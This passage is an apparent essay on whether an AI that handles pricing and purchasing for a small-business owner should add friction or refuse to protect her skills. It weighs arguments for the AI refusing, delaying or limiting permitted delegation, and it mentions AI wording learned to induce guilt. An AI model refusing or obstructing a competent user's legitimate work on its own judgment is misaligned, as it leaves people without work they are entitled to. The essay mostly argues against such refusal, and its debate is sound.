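Some people will cheat on these checks. In an early pilot of the programming trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Those participants were strangers doing a paid task, whereas the owner would be deceiving only herself, but she is busy on Fridays and might skip a month. If she does, the AI could record it and mention it when she next renews its authority over prices.

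The exercise could reveal problems that have nothing to do with skill. She might find that the current supplier prices exist only in the AI's files, or that nobody knows the password for the ordering site. An hour spent fixing either problem could help her more in an outage than a year of practice. Passing also carries a risk, since proof that she can still do the work may make her more comfortable handing over the rest.

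### Doing a job and being able to judge it

The owner may never want to price ordinary jobs again but may still want to know whether the AI prices them well. People often judge work they can't do themselves. For example, a restaurant critic who can't cook can still judge a meal by tasting it.

Judging is harder when mistakes don't show. Customers complain about a rude email but not about an underpriced valve, and if a price is too high, they may buy elsewhere without saying why. To notice either pricing mistake, the seller has to work out roughly what the price should have been, which is most of the skill of pricing. This is consistent with the hidden-fault experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which the most skilled programmers did best.

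She probably needs less practice to judge the work than to do all of it herself. She may only need to know the usual margins and which materials have become more expensive, not every part number, so the check-in tests the two abilities separately. If she finds the planted errors but takes an hour to price four jobs, she can still supervise the AI, and an outage would mainly slow her down.

### Skills worth letting go

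Chin and colleagues regard delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person rarely needs the lost skill for anything important. By that standard, the owner can safely forget how to word a delivery confirmation. If the AI fails, her assistant can write one, and a clumsy email does little damage.

Pricing is a closer call. Suppose a week-long outage happens once every five years, and being out of practice would waste an extra 15 hours of her time during each one. Staying in practice then saves her an average of three hours a year, which doesn't justify a ten-hour check-in. But if the firm sells $2 million of parts a year and the AI's prices drift 1% too low, she loses $20,000 a year until someone notices. The check-in is worth ten hours mainly because it maintains her ability to spot bad prices, and an accountant who reviewed the margins every month might spot them nearly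 as well.

How long it would take to recover a skill matters too. She could relearn the ordering software in a morning, but a supplier who used to hold stock for her in a shortage may not do so once they have lost touch. If she decides to let her pricing skills lapse, she should first arrange a replacement, such as a second AI service, an up-to-date price list on paper, or a retired colleague who would come in for a week. She should do this while she can still tell whether the replacement is any good.

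## Can friction do the work of a refusal?

Suppose the owner fails two pricing checks in a row, thinks about it over a weekend, and on Monday tells the AI to take over pricing and purchasing permanently. The AI has already shown her the figures and reminded her of her own policy. It can now do as she asks or refuse. It helps to ask whether the AI was entitled to take those milder steps before asking whether they were enough.

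### Whose good is it for?

An obvious objection to refusal is that it is paternalistic. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own welfare, needs or values. An AI that won't choose suppliers for a business owner because she might lose touch with her trade comes close to this. Its defenders can reply that declining to help isn't interference, since a bookkeeper who turns down a client takes away none of the client's liberty. That is fair for one bookkeeper, but a company's AI can refuse the same request from millions of people, which makes its refusal more like a law.

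Paternalism is soft if it leaves every option open and hard if it removes some, so a pause is soft and a refusal is hard. The philosopher Joel Feinberg instead distinguished them by whether the person's choice is voluntary. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. In Feinberg's sense that is soft paternalism, even though the bystander uses force.

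Friction does less well on Feinberg's test. As Grossmann points out, a waiting period delays everyone, including people who have already thought hard, so it can override a fully voluntary choice, though only for a short time. Blocking a request, by contrast, could count as soft paternalism if the user has badly misunderstood it. The AI therefore has to find out what the user understands, and the simplest way is to ask.

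She can also answer a question with facts the AI doesn't have. For example, she may be planning to sell the firm in the spring, so her pricing skill will soon matter much less. If the AI is wrong to worry, a pause wastes her weekend, while a refusal takes away everything she would have gained. Grossmann cites the philosopher Scoccia's view that cooling-off periods for major financial or medical decisions may even enhance autonomy.

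### Friction that wears people down

In *Nudge, Not Sludge* (2018), the economist Richard Thaler used the word "sludge" for friction that makes it harder for people to do what is good for them. One of his examples was a trial newspaper subscription that readers could start online but cancel only by phoning London during office hours.

A well-meant question about dependence can become sludge too. Suppose a 15-minute questionnaire before each new delegation leads 30 owners in 100 to give up. If 10 of them changed their minds and 20 couldn't spare the time, the AI has in effect refused those 20 without admitting it or giving a reason they could dispute. The burden falls hardest on the busiest people, since a firm with an office manager can pass the form to someone else. The company would see only that 30 people had stopped, so it would have to ask them why.

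Sludge is most harmful when it protects the seller. Taking work back should never require more effort than handing it over. If the owner can hand over dealing with her suppliers in one tap but has to fill in a 15-minute form to take it back, the form increases her dependence.

Another worry is that friction could be manipulative. Cass Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. A button labelled "No, I don't care about my business" would be manipulative, and so would showing the owner only the three worst of the AI's 640 prices, even if all three were real. An honest pause is less likely to be manipulative, because it gives her time to think without pushing her towards an answer.

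An AI could also learn which wording is likely to change her mind. If a company rewards it for getting people to reconsider, it may learn that guilt works better than facts. The reward should depend on whether people, including those who went ahead, later think the question was fair.

Tomašev and colleagues warn of another abuse, the "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over a process and is there only to take the blame. If the AI makes the owner tick a box accepting responsibility for every price, but gives her no practical way to check the prices, the box protects only the provider.

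### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, treats reliance as healthy if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. Even then, Claude doesn't refuse in Anthropic's example. When a person relies on it for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

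Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. If a programmer asks for a fix that Claude thinks is poor, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt it. Anthropic adds that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. One of its five values is facilitating human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In passages on paternalism quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to an overlooked consequence or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it. But it must not treat its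 prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

Both companies would probably have the AI tell the owner its concern plainly on Monday and then do the work. They differ more in how they treat the AI's guess about her. Anthropic asks Claude to judge which kinds of reliance a person would endorse, which gives it a reason to raise the subject even if she never has. OpenAI puts more weight on the danger of acting on such a guess. The owner's words would help under either approach. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example in which the model compares job offers using a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but must state that assumption so the user can correct it. The owner's AI could do the same with her remark in March that she wanted to keep dealing with suppliers.

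These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic says much the same about Claude.

### Does a gentler tool make rule-makers gentler?

Some people hope friction will replace refusals, because a company that can ask people to wait has less need to stop them. Grossmann tested a similar idea on 2,702 American adults in November 2023. Each adult made a rule for a stranger, who would choose how many of 25 boxes to open. Each box opened paid $20, but one hidden box wiped out all the winnings.

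A player who opens $k$ boxes wins, on average,

$$20k\left(1-\frac{k}{25}\right)$$

dollars. The average is highest at 12 or 13 boxes, where it is about $125. At 20 boxes it falls to $80, and anyone who opens all 25 is certain to win nothing.

Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes, which is a hard restriction, or enter 25 to leave the player free. Grossmann varied when players decided. Some had to choose as soon as they learned the rules, some had to wait a day, and some chose at once but could revise their choice the next day. In a fourth group, the rule-maker decided whether the player should wait.

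The wait had no detectable effect on the caps, which averaged 17.4 boxes for players who chose at once, 17.7 for those who waited and 17.3 for those who could revise. Any effect must be small, because the data rule out a difference of one and a half boxes or more. Rule-makers who could impose the wait themselves also set an average cap of 17.7, and those who used the wait were no more lenient than those who didn't.

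When only a cap was available, 68% of rule-makers restricted the player. When they could also require a wait, 78% used at least one of the two, and 25% used both. So the wait, the softer tool, was used in addition to the cap and increased the total amount of restriction.

The rule-makers did expect waiting to change behaviour. On average, they predicted that a typical player would open 12.2 boxes when choosing immediately and 11.1 after waiting a day, and most thought players tended to open too many. Grossmann suggests that they wanted the wait for people who were slightly too bold and the cap for people who might do something extreme. He can't confirm this because he asked them only what the average player would do.

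The experiment examined how people make rules for others and did not test whether a wait improves decisions. Only four players played under these rules, one for each version. The rule-makers also faced no penalty for combining the two restrictions, while a company that annoys its users may lose them. Grossmann adds that a calm calculation about boxes may not resemble an emotional decision such as buying a gun.

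Still, it is a reason to doubt that a good pause will automatically lead an AI company to refuse less. The owner could end up with both a waiting period for purchasing and a ban on delegating contracts, even if each is defensible on its own. A company that presents friction as an alternative to refusal should be able to say which refusal it has dropped.

### She thinks it over and says yes

A person can read every figure, wait out every weekend delay and still delegate. Defenders of friction can reply that this is a good outcome, because the original problem was that the owner never decided how much of her firm to hand over, and after the wait she does decide.

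An owner's yes is stronger evidence that her request is sound if the prompt was good at exposing mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 owners who make this request are mistaken, and a strong prompt leads six of those 20 to change their minds without deterring anyone else. Of the 94 who still say yes, 14 are mistaken, or about 15%. Refusing all 94 would do more good than harm only if a mistake harms an owner more than 5.7 times as much as a sound delegation helps her. If a sound delegation saves her 300 hours a year, a mistaken one would have to waste more than 1,700, which is most of a working year.

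If the prompt is so mild that it changes only one mistaken decision in 50, almost 20% of those who go ahead are still mistaken, and the ratio falls to 4.1. So a second yes means little if the prompt didn't get her to think. Even then, refusing would make sense on these terms only if the AI expected a very large loss.

The case for refusal is stronger if the user's judgment has faded along with her skill. After two years away from purchasing, she may reflect sincerely and still miss what is wrong with the AI's plan. Asking her again won't fix that. She could bring in someone who still knows the trade, or she could have set a limit while she still knew it herself.

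People disagree about how firmly an AI should hold her to such a limit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user then asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model checks once and places the order if the user confirms the exception. It shouldn't ask at all about cupcakes for a child's class, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. The blogger thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves to rules that take considerable effort to undo.

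One question is probably enough for a limit on sweets. For a limit that protects a firm, there is a good case for letting the owner choose something stronger, such as a two-week delay or a requirement that her accountant consent. A refusal she asked for in advance is much easier to defend than one the AI came up with itself, because it carries out her own decision. She should still have a way to override the limit, because she may have been wrong when she set it.

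### When other people bear the harm

The owner's consent covers only her own losses. If the AI's purchasing plan would cheat a supplier, her weekend of reflection doesn't protect the supplier. Stopping her wouldn't be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because it wouldn't be done for her own good.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to get an airline to waive a $150 flight-change fee by any means necessary, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. Clubic reports that the model may not invent a death in the family and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A pause would not solve the problem, because the lie would be just as unfair to the airline the next day. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side when it negotiates for someone.

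Many effects on others aren't wrongs, however. If the AI moves the firm's orders to a cheaper factory, a family workshop may lose a customer, but the firm's owner would have been entitled to make the same switch herself. The AI should refuse an act that would be wrong if the owner did it herself. Otherwise, it can point out who will lose out and leave the choice to her.

OpenAI's October revision made controlling and communicating side effects a principle that users can explicitly override. thezvi regrets this, although he reports a view that little changes in practice. An owner can sensibly waive a warning about her own inconvenience, but she has no right to waive one on behalf of her neighbours.

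One firm forgetting how to buy valves doesn't harm society, but millions of delegations that are each reasonable could lead to gradual disempowerment. Prompting the owner to consider her own interests won't address this harm, because her share of it is tiny. Refusing her request would hardly reduce it either.

Refusing everybody might reduce it, but then a private company would be deciding how much of the economy people may hand to machines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company doesn't want its models to take on such a role. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and the models should follow the Spec and their instructions instead of pursuing that goal autonomously. The best reply to this worry is therefore a public rule. If a legislature requires a person to approve every dismissal or loan, competitors have to obey the rule too, and voters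 can change it. The AI can help by telling the owner that such a rule exists and refusing to help her evade it.

### Steps she can't take back

Friction depends on the user being able to act on second thoughts. If she has signed a five-year purchasing contract or dismissed the only employee who knows the suppliers, changing her mind later may not help. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to require explicit confirmation before any irreversible or highly consequential action.

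Confirmation alone is weak protection, because many people approve dangerous commands. The AI can often do better by making the step smaller. It could propose a three-month contract, or send nine-tenths of the orders to the new supplier and the rest to the old one. She would lose some of the discount but could switch back more easily. Where no smaller step is possible, a longer wait and a second person's agreement are reasonable.

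Irreversibility doesn't by itself justify a refusal. People are entitled to sell their firms, retire and have children, none of which they can easily undo. The argument for refusing becomes strong only when the loss would be ruinous and the AI has good grounds to think the person doesn't understand it.

Dependence also becomes hard to reverse even when no single step is irreversible. The AI could track this by roughly estimating how long the firm would need to resume running its own purchasing. The estimate might be two days in January and two months by the following winter. If the owner sets a two-week limit at the start, the AI can raise the matter before she crosses it, while a smaller change is still enough.

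### The tool next door

An owner who dislikes the AI's questions can switch to a product without them. Providers know this, and they also gain when people get more done with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, in place of permission prompts, which shows how attractive removing prompts can be. It reports that among organisations that adopted this mode, people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though keener programmers may have been more likely to use it. In October the company announced that the same default would spread to most Claude apps on several paid plans, so it would reach people who never write code.

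The approval data gave Anthropic a sound safety reason to drop those prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted the new mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. But the prompts were about dangerous actions and had little to do with whether people were losing a skill. A question about dependence interrupts people in the same way, and if it works, they use the product less, so probably no team at a software company would fight to keep it.

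Other firms can remove it too. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it discusses, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. A company that sells automated purchasing has a clear incentive to ask Claude not to mention how much its customers rely on it. Claude might not comply, because Anthropic wants it to be more sceptical of instructions that could do more harm.

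Competition is a bigger problem for refusal than for friction. A person can put up with a five-minute question, but if the AI refuses, they have to go elsewhere to get the work done, and the next tool may give no warnings at all. Friction is still risky for the provider early on, when a customer has little to lose and can leave over one annoying question. After two years, leaving would be hard, so the provider could add much more friction without losing the customer, but by then the questions come late and the provider earns more by staying quiet.

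Some customers may want a product that protects their skills, just as some people install apps to limit their phone use. For the rest, a regulator could adapt the safety floors that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which are checks that no provider may skip for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions or handling health data. They also worry that safety could become a luxury good if only expensive services include careful checks. Their floors are for verifying work, but a similar rule could address dependence by requiring every provider to show customers what they have delegated. Requiring disclosure is much easier than requiring refusal, because a regulator would struggle to define too much delegation.

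### More friction where more is at stake

Tomašev and colleagues start from the "zone of indifference", a term in management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They expect AI agents to have such a zone and the people who approve the agents' work to develop one too. To counter this, they propose friction that increases with the stakes and the uncertainty. When something unexpected happens, for example, the system might ask the person for a justification or make them step in.

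Permissions would follow the same pattern. An agent could have standing permission for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it would get permission only when needed and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. If the agent began to behave oddly, the system would withdraw its permissions automatically.

Existing products already do some of this. In its automatic mode, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Clubic describes an OpenAI example in which the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. It may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would benefit the user. In another example, a user lets the model pay a supplier's regular bills below $5,000 without asking, but the model may still have to stop because of the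 supplier's bank details.

For the owner, a standard valve price would need no friction, a first order from an unknown supplier would need a reason, and a five-year contract would need a wait. This is a sensible way to ration her attention, but Tomašev and colleagues propose it as a framework and report no trial of it.

The rule doesn't account for dependence. The AI's routine prices are low in stakes and, after a year of good results, low in uncertainty, so the system would let all 2,000 through without prompting the owner. As the AI improves, the uncertainty falls further and the friction disappears, just as she is losing the last of her skill. The rule therefore needs a third input, which is how hard it would be for her to take the work back. That input should trigger a question when the AI's role expands or when her time to recover passes the limit she chose, but it shouldn't add friction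 to individual quotes.

### The responses side by side

| Response | What it changes | Strength of the evidence | Cost to the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What she knows about her total reliance | Weak for general notices; promising but short-term for brief personal feedback | A minute of reading, and some privacy | She ignores it, or takes the figure as permission to delegate more |
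| Pause | When she decides, and how long she thinks | Mixed; best when people know their options during the wait | A delay of hours or days | She has already decided, or doesn't think about it |
| Delegation policy | The terms, before a request tempts her | Fairly good for limits that people choose for themselves on phones; indirect for AI | Time to write it, approve exceptions and renew it | She never writes one, or loosens it bit by bit |
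| Skill check-in | Whether she can still do or judge the work | Good that practice preserves skill; indirect for AI users | About ten hours a year in the owner's case | She skips it, or passes and feels safe delegating more |
| Refusal | Whether this AI does the work | Little direct evidence about dependence | Everything the delegation would have saved | She splits up the request or uses another tool |

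The options that require the least from the owner are also the easiest to ignore. A check-in takes real work, but it is the only option that leaves her better able to act if she later changes her mind. Refusal is the only option that works without her cooperation when she decides, which is its main attraction in an emergency. Over a year, though, it depends on her cooperation because she can always go elsewhere.

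### When would each side go further?

People who favour refusal usually want it for only some risky delegations. A reasonable version of their view is that an AI should refuse when the likely loss is severe and hard to reverse, and the user either can't judge that loss or won't be the one to bear it. The AI should also refuse when friction and other milder steps have clearly failed. The standard for failure needs to be set in advance, such as two missed reviews followed by a failed check, because otherwise supporters of refusal could treat any decision they dislike as a failure of friction.

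Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. These reasons apply well to refusing to falsify a supplier's invoice but not to refusing to price valves, because the harm from delegating the pricing is slow and uncertain and depends on what the owner wants from her working life.

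People who favour friction would escalate too, but for different reasons. They would move from a disclosure to a pause when the AI's role is about to grow, and from a pause to a check-in or a second person's advice when the owner may no longer be able to judge the work. They would stop escalating once the owner gave informed consent. They would accept a refusal if she had asked for one beforehand, if the act would wrong somebody else, or if she were in a crisis and likely to want something different the next day.

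The two sides really disagree about a competent adult who understands the risk, harms nobody else and is about to give up an ability she may never recover. A defender of refusal would say that her later self deserves protection from a choice she won't be able to undo. A defender of friction would reply that she makes choices like that all her life and an AI has no special right to veto this one. The owner's request on Monday is close to this case, but a firm can pay to hire a buyer and relearn a trade, so the argument for a veto is weak.

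The AI could still decline the "for good" part of her request. It could take over the pricing and purchasing on Monday, but its authority would end after three months unless she renewed it. If the provider applies that limit to everyone and explains it before they sign up, the AI doesn't have to pass judgment on her, and she gets the work done in the meantime.
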